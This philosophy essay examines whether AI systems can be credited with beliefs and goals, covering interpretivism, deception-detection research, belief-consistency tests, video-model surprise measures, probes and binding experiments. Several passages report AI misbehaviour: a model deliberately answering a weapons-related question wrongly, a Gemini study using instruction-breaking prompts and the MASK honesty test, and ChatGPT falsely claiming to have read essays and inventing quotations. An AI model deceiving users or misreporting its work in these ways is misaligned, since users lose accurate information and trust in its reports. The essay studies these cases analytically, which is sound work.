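A thought log seems to assume that there is one correct list of a system's attitudes. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a talk at the 2026 meeting of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, questions this assumption. It targets interpretivism, the view that a system has whatever attitudes make the best rational sense of its behaviour and internal organisation. Quine and Davidson held that more than one interpretation can meet this standard. If so, several incompatible logs might fit an AI system equally well, and which one we got would depend on how we chose to interpret the system. The talk concludes that we must either reject interpretivism or justify constraints strict enough to leave only one log.

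Chalmers has part of an answer, because he relies on the information principle as well as rationality. The behaviour of the hen that avoids striped caterpillars was also compatible with her wanting to be ill and believing that green ones would make her ill. Suppose we looked inside her and found a state linking stripes with illness, which she acquired when a striped caterpillar made her ill, and no state linking green with illness. On the information principle, this counts strongly against saying that she wants to be ill. But a follower of Quine could say that adopting the principle is also our choice. The principle also doesn't help us distinguish thoughts about rabbits from thoughts about rabbit stages, since whatever correlates with one correlates with the other.

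Some of the remaining indeterminacy is harmless. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give the example of someone who gets to the office and realises he left his keycard at home. There may be no fact about whether he believes it is on the bed, in a coat pocket or on some flat surface. A log entry of "the keycard is at home" would be good enough.

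It would be much worse if one log listed a system's desire to help its user and another listed a desire to mislead him. But logs that differ this much would normally imply different behaviour in some situation, even if nobody has tried it yet. In that case one log is wrong, and we don't know which. The abstract of the talk does not clearly distinguish between lacking evidence about which log is right and there being no fact about which is right. The lack of evidence is already a serious problem for safety, because a log could fit everything a system has done so far and be wrong about what it does next.

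### What does a chatbot want?

Smith and his colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted clear examples of AI systems deceiving people on purpose, so they could test ways to detect it. To label an example, they had to know what the system believed and what it was trying to achieve. They follow Daniel Dennett in holding that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with that belief. They call beliefs, desires and actions an intentional triad, in which knowing two often lets us work out the third.

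We can usually start from an animal's desires, because feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses about what it is after in most situations. Nobody doubted that the infants who crawled towards the crackers wanted crackers, so the researchers could use their choices to find out what they remembered. We have no such starting point for a language model. Scoring well on the measure that its training optimised is an obvious candidate for its goal, but Smith and colleagues compare this to saying that every animal's goal is to spread its genes. Spreading genes may explain how foxes came to chase rabbits, but it isn't a fox's goal when it chases one.

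Actions are also less helpful as evidence of belief in a chatbot than in an animal. Malcolm's dog shows where it thinks the cat is by running there. In an ordinary conversation, a chatbot only outputs text, so we can't compare what it says with what it does. If it outputs two contradictory sentences, we don't know which to treat as its belief.

One of the cases they discuss shows how much depends on the goal. A user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses. He adds that the correct answer will help him make a biological weapon, that a wrong answer will make his project fail, and that he wants only a letter in reply. The model outputs "C", which is wrong. According to success semantics, the belief behind this answer is true if the answer would achieve the model's goal, so the belief changes with the goal we assume:

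| Assumed goal | When "C" achieves it | Belief behind the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the user the correct answer | When C is correct | C is correct |
| Make the user's project fail | When C is wrong | C is wrong |
| Follow the instruction to reply with one letter | Whatever the correct answer is | None about viruses |
| Give the answer that raters would prefer | When raters would prefer C | Raters would prefer C |

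The model has made an honest mistake on the first interpretation and is deceiving the user on the second. We can't use the theory to decide between them, because we must know the model's goal before we can use the theory to infer its belief. We might ask the same question without mentioning a weapon. If the model then answers correctly, an honest mistake looks less likely, but only if the model has the same belief in both conversations.

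When Smith and colleagues tried this on the model Gemma 3 27B, it often gave the letter and then added that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. Someone who wanted to deceive the user would hardly tell him that. The researchers suggest that the model was inclined both to refuse and to obey the single-letter instruction, and that a wrong answer was a compromise. They also allow that it may have been trying to deceive the user but been unable to leave out its usual disclaimer.

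Whyte's appeal to reinforcement does not settle what the model's goal is. Developers reinforce whatever produces highly rated answers, which suggests the last line of the table. But Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, point out that non-expert raters often prefer a response that convincingly supports their mistake. A convincing imitation of a correct answer can therefore reinforce the model's behaviour as well as a correct answer does, just as the soya fake might reinforce Fido's digging. And if the model always wants high ratings, all its beliefs turn out to be about raters, even when the conversation is about viruses or chess.

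### Giving the system a goal

We could avoid guessing a system's goal by giving it one. The designers of a language agent connect a language model to files that record the agent's observations, plans and goals in English. In the simulated town of Smallville, one agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent then invited every resident and asked what activities they would like. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that, according to several leading theories, agents like this have beliefs and desires.

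Robert Stalnaker's theory defines belief and desire in terms of each other, so it allows for a hen that wants to be ill. The written goal rules out such interpretations only if the system treats the sentence as we would and has no other aims that matter more. In Smallville, the invitations are good evidence that both conditions are met, because they would be hard to explain without the party.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) used stated goals to test whether a model's answers were consistent with one another. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying which player is secretly the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They used 16 prompts for each case. In three they asked how likely something was, and in the other 13 they asked for a decision,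 usually with a stated threshold, cost or payoff.

Suppose a model can bet that a certain player is the werewolf, gaining *r* points if he is and losing one point if he is not. If its degree of belief that he is the werewolf is *p*, its expected gain is *pr* − (1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is greater than 1 ÷ (*r* + 1). A model trying to maximise its points should therefore take the bet at four points if *p* is above 20%, and at two points if *p* is above 33%. If such a model accepts the first bet and declines the second, its degree of belief is between 20% and 33%.

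Smolin and Wilder inferred a single number for each case from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. They measured how often the predictions ranked cases in the right order, where guessing would score 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker models scored much lower. Weaker models' decisions also depended on the wording of the prompt. For example, they often needed to be more confident to make the same choice when the prompt described it as a bet. This effect was largely absent in the strongest models.

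In these tasks, the best models of 2026 behave as if one degree of belief lies behind their answers to quite different questions. This is better evidence of belief than a single fluent answer, but it doesn't show what a model aims at when nobody has stated the payoffs. The inferred degree of belief may also differ from what the model really takes to be likely. If a model consistently answered as though the werewolf were innocent, the method would infer a belief that the model was only pretending to have.

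### Running the same test again

In some ways, language models are much easier to study than animals. A rat may learn something from every test, and Packard and McGaugh started each of their rats from the opposite arm only twice. Researchers can run a model thousands of times from the same starting point, changing one sentence of the prompt each time. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. To find out which, we could see whether it gives up when the owner is clearly sceptical. With a model, researchers can vary what the other person seems to believe as often as they like.

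Researchers can also read and change a model's internal states. Packard and McGaugh used lidocaine to disable part of a rat's brain, whereas researchers can alter one pattern of activity in a network and see which outputs change. They can therefore test both what a state correlates with and how the system uses it. But Chalmers finds that current methods are better suited to states like beliefs, and it is not obvious how to extend them to goals, where we need them most.

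Altering the prompt also has a drawback, since it can change the belief that the researcher wants to test. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different AI model. Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen under ordinary questioning, and stopped only when they presented convincing evidence or used prompts designed to make it break its instructions. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect as telling it that it was Qwen. They concluded that the original prompt had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, so it wasn't lying.

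Other prompts seem to produce only role-play. In one scenario from MASK, a test of honesty in AI models, the model is a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply described the agent's posture and voice, as a short story would. When the researchers followed MASK prompts with a request to stop role-playing, Gemini almost always identified itself correctly. It's therefore risky to assume that a model has the same beliefs in one conversation as in another. If we move the cat while the dog isn't looking, we don't usually have to worry that the dog's beliefs about its own identity have changed too.

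It is also unclear whether the beliefs belong to the model as a whole or to the model in a particular conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about 30 cases per area, in five separate runs per case, and asked for a probability five times after each run. About half the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which run preceded them. Copies of the same model can thus end up with different degrees of belief after reading the same question, so a thought log might have to describe a particular conversation rather than the whole model.

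### Whether a chatbot can be wrong and know it

Davidson holds that a believer needs the concept of belief, and so the idea that it might be mistaken. Chatbots often output sentences like "I was wrong about that" where they are appropriate. Stone and Stojnić discuss a 2025 exchange in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. Its output included a claim to have read the essays, praise for them, and supposed quotations that were not in them. When she objected, it output an apology and an explanation that it had been unable to open some of her links. The explanation falsely implied that it had read the other essays.

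Like Davidson's surprise about the coin, the apology contrasts an earlier claim with the truth. But a system could produce such an apology just by learning what usually follows a complaint, without checking the earlier claim against anything. Stone and Stojnić argue that chatbots' sentences nevertheless have their ordinary meanings. On their view, the conventions and processes behind human language are enough to make the output true or false, and the chatbot needs no beliefs, intentions or mind. If that's right, we can't infer that a chatbot believes what it says just because its sentences have meaning.

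Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, first defend the idea that a model, like a library or photocopier, passes on meanings that people created. They argue that even new sentences can inherit their meaning from the human text in the training data. New names are harder to explain this way. When they asked for a story that gave a historical figure a new name, a model used "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre. It could not have copied that use of the name, and on a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to refer to someone. They take this as some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions, but acknowledge that one could instead revise the theory of names or deny that "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone.

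Davidson would want more than well-placed sentences, since he required a creature to interpret another speaker while both respond to the same object. A chatbot that only exchanges text has someone to talk to, but it has access to the essays or the cat only through words. A system that writes and runs computer programs comes closer to meeting the requirement, because it and its user can both check whether a program works. If it apologised for a mistake, then corrected the program and withdrew other claims that depended on the mistake, it would be doing much more of what Davidson required. A system that only apologised would be imitating this, but it might still have beliefs, since Davidson never showed that belief requires the idea of error.

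### Contents we have no words for

Even if an AI system has thoughts, we may not be able to express them. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, imagine a community in which people are dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather data, traffic records and much else, and identifies a crucial factor. It points to some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor may be real, although no word or phrase of ours applies to just these things.

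Fido's concept of a bone raised a similar problem, but at least we could see what he was digging for. In the imagined case, we know that the system is putting things into a category, so we might learn the category from examples. Cappelen and Dever then imagine a system that draws maps and keeps changing its methods, until its maps combine space, time and politics in ways we can't follow. We might then not even know what kind of content to look for in the maps.

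They add that a system's English output may not have the content those words have in English. A system that outputs "Lucie is high risk" might be using our words for a category of its own. This seems compatible with Stone and Stojnić's view, because the sentence could have its ordinary meaning while the state that produced it has a different content. A chatbot's words may therefore mislead us about its internal states, a problem that doesn't arise with dogs because they produce no words.

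Davidson's method of interpretation might not help, because we may have no categories that match the system's and because the method needs beliefs and desires to work with. Cappelen and Dever think that familiar AI systems probably have "nothing like desires" and have states that are only somewhat like beliefs. They suggest two other approaches. One is to look for a content of ours that is similar to the system's or forms part of it, as a description in words captures part of a painting. The other is to add the system's content to our language. We can easily stipulate that "gloobish" means "has whatever feature makes the red light flash", but this doesn't tell us what the feature is. To make "gloobish" mean the feature itself, we would need to know how the system's states get their content.

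There must be a limit on what counts as alien content. Cappelen and Dever imagine someone who claims that a pet rock is saying that it's snowing, because rocks get their meanings from the positions of their quartz crystals. We can reject this claim because the crystals do nothing that a content could explain. The category in the data-mining case would have a stronger claim to count as content if it helped the system predict who would die young. Chalmers allows for propositions that our language can't express, and suggests that a thought log might need new notation for them.

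### What sceptics can still say

In the 1960s, users of Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA felt they were talking to a sympathetic listener, although it only rearranged their words by simple rules. Lederman and Mahowald say that attitudes such as beliefs and goals explain a system's behaviour well if they let us predict it accurately, in many circumstances, without too much work. Attitudes don't explain ELIZA's behaviour well, because its simple rules predict its mistakes better. Lederman and Mahowald think the case for attributing attitudes to a modern language model is stronger, because we have no comparably simple explanation of its behaviour. This argument will persuade only those who already accept that being predictable in this way is enough for belief.

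Some sceptics require a certain kind of internal process for thought. According to *How LLMs Might Think* (2026), a model without sentence-like representations could not think by inference, and there is some evidence that current networks have only a limited ability to combine parts systematically. Even a model with sentence-like representations would not be inferring if it moved from one to the next by association, regardless of their structure. This is a reasonable requirement for inference, but it may not apply to belief in general. Malcolm's dog might also think without sentences, and on Camp's view a baboon might track rank in something like a branching diagram.

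Others hold that belief requires consciousness. As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe his view, Eric Schwitzgebel holds that a believer is disposed to have certain experiences as well as to act and reason in certain ways. On this view, an unconscious system that acted and reasoned in the right ways would be a borderline case of a believer.

*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) replies that arguments meant to debunk machine minds often assume what they are supposed to prove. It defends attributing mental states to language models as long as the attributions are metaphysically undemanding. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue further that language models meet key conditions of several theories of representation, including informational and teleosemantic ones. But a state in a frog can also meet such conditions, and that state may not be a belief.

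Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. The sceptic would have to say what else belief requires, and should apply the same standard to animals. If belief also requires a certain kind of internal structure, more evidence about what models output won't settle whether they have beliefs, and we have to look inside the networks.

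## Tests for objects, structure and modes of presentation in neural networks

Some models predict what will come next in a video, so researchers can give them a version of the looking-time tests used with infants. Researchers can calculate how far each prediction was from what happened, instead of measuring looking time.

### Surprise in video models

Meta trained V-JEPA to fill in hidden parts of ordinary videos. Its encoder turns video into lists of numbers that summarise what the video shows, and its predictor estimates the list for a hidden part rather than the missing pixels. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) gave V-JEPA the first frames of a video and compared its prediction with the encoder's summary of what came next. They called the difference between the two lists the model's surprise.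 For example, if the predicted list were (2, 5, 1) and the actual list (2, 3, 2), the surprise would be 0 + 2 + 1 = 3.

The two videos in each pair were alike except that something impossible happened in one, such as a ball rolling behind a screen and never reappearing. The model got a pair right if its surprise was greater for the impossible video. V-JEPA got 98% of pairs right on IntPhys and 66% and 62% on two other sets, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that predicts pixels and two large models that answer questions in text did little better than untrained networks.

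Untrained networks scored 58% on some videos about whether objects need support, so some pairs of videos must differ in ways unrelated to physics. Smaller V-JEPA models, tested one principle at a time, had no significant advantage over untrained networks on collisions or on whether solid things can pass through each other. In *IntPhys 2*, Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) found that most models were at chance on a harder set of videos that people judged almost perfectly.

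A further problem is that some movements may simply be harder to predict than others. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, tested a later version, V-JEPA 2, on videos of a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. The ball then either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling:

| | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling |
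|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible | Impossible |
| Opening | Impossible | Possible |

The stopping ball moved in the same way whether it was over the platform or the opening, and so did the falling ball. Over 256 versions of the scene, the model's average error was higher when the ball stopped, in both settings. With the platform, its error was therefore higher when the ball stopped, which is possible, than when it fell through, which is not. Someone who had tested only the opening would have missed this and concluded that V-JEPA 2 expects unsupported things to fall.

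Critics of Baillargeon's rotating-screen experiment similarly worried that the full swing gave infants more movement to watch. In both cases, researchers can check this with a setting where the same movement is possible. But infants can also search for a hidden toy, and a model that only predicts video does nothing comparable.

Some newer models take both video and actions as input. *LeWorldModel* (2026) reports that surprise in one of these models was higher when an object jumped to a random place than when the clip was unaltered. The model could have been reacting to sudden change of any kind, since Hristov and colleagues found that changing colours also raised the error of such models.

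Averaging a model's error over a whole video can also hide what caused the error. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked where and when each impossible event became visible, and measured the error there separately. They tested whether models expect objects to move on continuous paths. One V-JEPA model, trained on video from cameras worn by three young children, scored about 80% when they measured error across the whole picture, but only about 54% when they measured it just where the violation was visible. Much of the higher score therefore came from differences elsewhere in the picture. A larger model scored slightly higher on the local measure (73%) than on the whole picture (68%). Xu and Cai note that total looking time has a similar weakness, because infants can react to one part of a display without looking longer overall.

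Even a model that passed all these tests might have learned only which features tend to follow which, as Hildebrandt, Lonnemann and Glauer proposed for infants. Their account has trouble explaining the case of the two identical ducks, so the same display would be a good test for a video model.

### What a probe can show

A network may contain information that does not affect its prediction error. Researchers look for it with a probe, a small program that learns to predict the right answer for an example from the network's internal states. They record these states while the network processes many examples, train the probe on the states and the right answers, and test it on new examples. With V-JEPA 2, Hristov and colleagues' probe distinguished possible events from impossible ones about 58% of the time in new scenes. The states therefore carried a little information about what was possible,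 even though the model's error did not reliably reflect it.

A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe decodes. We can infer past droughts from an oak's rings, but no part of the oak uses the rings as a record of drought. A powerful enough probe may even compute an answer that the network never computes.

The probe's success also doesn't show what the state represents. The researcher chose the labels, and the probe would do just as well if the state represented something else that correlated with those labels in the examples. The same problem arose with the list of what triggers Fido's bone-recogniser.

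### Which parts of a picture belong together

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, used probes to test whether image models represent which parts of a picture belong to one object. A vision transformer divides a picture into small squares, called patches, and produces a list of numbers for each. If two patches have the lists *x* and *y*, the most successful probe in effect multiplied each number in one list by each number in the other, weighted the products and added them up:

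score = Σ *w*ᵢⱼ *x*ᵢ *y*ⱼ + *b*

It learned the weights *w* and the constant *b* from examples, and a high score meant "same object".

With DINOv2-Large, a model that learned from pictures without labels, the probe was right about 90.2% of pairs. Always answering "different" would have been right 72.6% of the time, because most pairs of patches come from different objects. With a model that had learned by filling in missing pixels, the probe reached only 76.3%, so this information does not come automatically with the design of the network. The researchers also used a picture of a red boat and three red cars, two of them identical. The middle layers of the network increasingly separated these objects, but later layers tended to group all the cars together. (The middle layers of V-JEPA 2 are also the best starting point for telling possible from impossible events, according to *Interpreting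 Physics in Video World Models* (2026).)

"Same object" may not be the right label for what the probe reads. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that the result depended on how far apart the patches were. In one set of photographs, the probability that the probe grouped two patches of the same object fell from 0.69 for close neighbours to 0.44 for patches more than fifteen squares apart. It dropped quickly at first and then levelled off, roughly following

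*P* = *a* × e^(−*d* ÷ 5.5) + 0.43

where *d* is the distance in patches and *a* is a constant. The size of the drop also depended on the type of probe, so only the existence of a drop can safely be attributed to the network. The probe was about 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same kind than two of different kinds. It grouped a part, such as a handle, with the whole mug as readily as it grouped two patches of the mug.

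So the state may stand for something like "close by, and of the same kind", which usually picks out a single object. A feature-placer could represent that too. The separation of identical cars is evidence that the state registers more than kind, but the cars were also in different places. A picture of two similar rabbits huddled together would be a harder test. Infants have also passed tests that a single photograph cannot provide, such as the moving-rod test. The results for both infants and networks could also be described in terms of parts that belong together, without mentioning whole objects.

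Li and colleagues then changed the network's states to test whether this affected performance on a task. A program that used the unchanged states to outline individual objects scored 35.1%. Its score fell to 28.2% when they shuffled the part of each state that the probe relied on among the patches of a picture, and rose to 37.0% when they gave all the patches of an object the same average signal. The rise is better evidence than the fall, because many kinds of damage would lower a score. The researchers say they have not established a causal relationship between the information the probe relied on and success at such tasks.

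### Who lives where

We learn more from changing a network's state if the change produces a particular new answer instead of just a worse one. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, made changes like this in the language model LLaMA. In their example, the model reads that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. To answer that Bob lives in Bangkok, it needs to represent which person goes with which country, not only that the text mentions two people and two countries.

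Feng and Steinhardt suspected that the model attaches something like a coloured tag to each name and country: red for Alice and France, and blue for Bob and Thailand. To answer a question about Bob, it looks for the country with Bob's tag. They proposed that each tag is a list of numbers that the model adds to those for the word:

- State at "France" = numbers for France + red tag
- State at "Thailand" = numbers for Thailand + blue tag

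They tested this in four steps:

1. They ran the model on many texts of this form, with different names and countries, and recorded its states at the countries.
2. They subtracted the average state at the first country from the average state at the second. The same countries could appear in either place, so on average they cancelled out, leaving the blue tag minus the red tag.
3. They ran the model on a text like the one about Alice and Bob, added this difference to the state at "France" and subtracted it from the state at "Thailand". France now had the blue tag and Thailand the red one.
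4. They asked where each person lived.

If they were right, the model should now answer that Alice lives in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. The share of answers that matched the text fell from 99% to 0% for the first person and from 100% to 3% for the second. Swapping the tags on the names instead had almost the same effect. Swapping both sets of tags restored the original answers, as expected if only the match between tags matters. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. Tags taken from texts about coloured shapes also worked fairly well in texts about where people live.

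This is good evidence of structure because the state for France can combine with either person's tag, much as the Generality Constraint requires, and the model uses the tags to answer. A probe could have shown only that the information was present, not that the model used it. Feng and Steinhardt say for brevity that the model "believes" a text, but they do not claim that it has beliefs as people do.

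### What the tags stand for

Changing a tag shows its effect on the model's answers without settling what the tag stands for. The red tag might mean only "first pair in the list". Feng and Steinhardt found that altering word positions inside the model made little difference to its answers, but a tag could still record the order in which the pairs appeared. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) reports that later work found a signal for order that controls which things go together.

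Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested the alternatives by copying a state from one run of a model into another. In the first run, the model reads that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and has to say what Tim loves. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. Just before the model looks up its answer in the first run, the researchers replace its state at the end of the question with the state from the second run. The new answer depends on what that state carries:

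| What the copied state carries | Answer in the first run |
|---|---|
| The second pair | Jam |
| The pair with Ann in it | Ale |
| A pointer to the word "pie" | Pie |
| Nothing that affects the answer | Tea |

The researchers found the first three kinds of information in nine models. With twenty pairs, position alone usually determined the answer for the first and last pairs. For middle pairs, it accounted for only about 20% of answers in the model they studied most closely. A formula that combined all three kinds predicted that model's probabilities with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula using only exact position scored 0.44, worse than treating every answer as equally likely. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) also found that position worked well at the ends of a list and poorly in the middle.

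So the state used to find the answer may mean "the second one" or "the one that goes with Ann", depending on the model, its training and the list. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) found that models trained only on text relied on position, while models also trained on images matched the content.

The same doubt arises about Cheney and Seyfarth's baboons. A listener might think of a female as that individual, or only as whoever holds second place in family A. Researchers could test the listener again after the ranks have changed, though they can't copy a state from one moment of a baboon's life to another.

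*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) found that when a question depends on who goes with what, models look up the pairing again in the text and do not keep it in one lasting record. Answering is therefore more like looking again than remembering. Because the text is available throughout, these experiments don't test Camp's condition about absent things.

The texts in these experiments are also very simple. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) acknowledges that its texts contain only boxes named by letters, one-word objects and a single swap. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* points out that people in ordinary texts stand in several relations at once, so a model must also track which relation is which. If Ann loves pie and sells jam, a single tag linking her to both foods would not show which one she loves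 and which one she sells.

### Right answers without reusable parts

A network can also answer correctly without the kind of structure Feng and Steinhardt found. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks to continue patterns of the form ABA or ABB. For example, after "dog cup cup", a network should complete "tree shoe" with "shoe". In some training sets, half the words appeared only as A and half only as B. A network could then learn which role each word plays without learning the pattern.

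Networks with this training were still almost perfect on new examples of the same kind. Li and Webb then changed the state that should carry the role from A to B, or the reverse. This switched 98% of answers to those of the opposite pattern in networks that had seen every word in both roles, but almost none in networks that had seen each word in only one role. When the words exchanged roles, networks with this one-sided training failed with a vocabulary of 100 words but did well with larger vocabularies.

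An animal experiment that trained and tested with the same items would leave the same doubt. Gary Marcus and colleagues avoided it in a 1999 study of seven-month-old infants. The infants heard made-up syllables in one of these two patterns, then distinguished the patterns in completely new syllables. The bees that learned to match colours and then matched striped patterns also passed such a test.

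### One fact from two directions

In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that language models often cannot retrieve a fact in the reverse of the direction they learned it, which they called the reversal curse. GPT-4 correctly answered questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" (Mary Lee Pfeiffer) 79% of the time, but questions like "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" only 33% of the time. This applies to facts learned in training; a model can usually reverse a fact in text it has just read. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that a fair test must ask for the correct inverse relation and not just swap the names, since "Rover is a dog" does not imply "A dog is Rover".

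*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that a simplified model trained on facts in only one direction does not favor the right answer when questioned in the other. Some training methods reduce this problem by hiding words anywhere in a sentence and having the model restore them from the words on both sides. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared such methods on four benchmarks. The models could answer in reverse only if training had also required them to predict the name they would later have to supply. Probes and comparisons of internal states suggested that the models had stored the two directions as separate entries, with little sign of a single representation of the fact. Testing whether the entries work separately would require altering one and checking whether answers in the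 other direction change.

This looks a little like Anna's situation, since the model can recall a fact when given one name but not the other. It also avoids one problem with the plus-maze, where the place and the turn were different contents, because "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise" describe the same relationship.

But Frege's test requires rejecting a fact, not just failing to retrieve it. You may be able to name a neighbour when you see her but picture no one when you hear her name. Both directions also involve the same two names for the same two people, so the difference may lie only in how the model retrieves the fact, not in how it represents either person.

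Animals show a similar asymmetry. In 1982, Murray Sidman and colleagues trained monkeys, baboons and children to choose one symbol when shown another. Most of the children could then make the reverse choice without more training, but the monkeys and baboons could not. The animals might have learned only which symbol to choose when shown another, so their failure doesn't show that they had two ways of thinking of a symbol.

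A closer parallel to Anna would use two names for one person. Researchers could train a model on texts in which a novelist, identified only by her pen name, wins a prize, on separate texts about a dentist under her real name, and on a text stating that both names belong to the same woman. They could then ask whether the dentist has won a prize, allowing "I don't know" as an answer. If the model answered "no", but "yes" once the question mentioned that she was the novelist, it would come much closer to rejecting under one name what it accepts under another. The researchers could also change the model's internal record of the prize when the question uses the pen name, and see whether its answers about the dentist change too. If they did, both names would probably lead to the same record.
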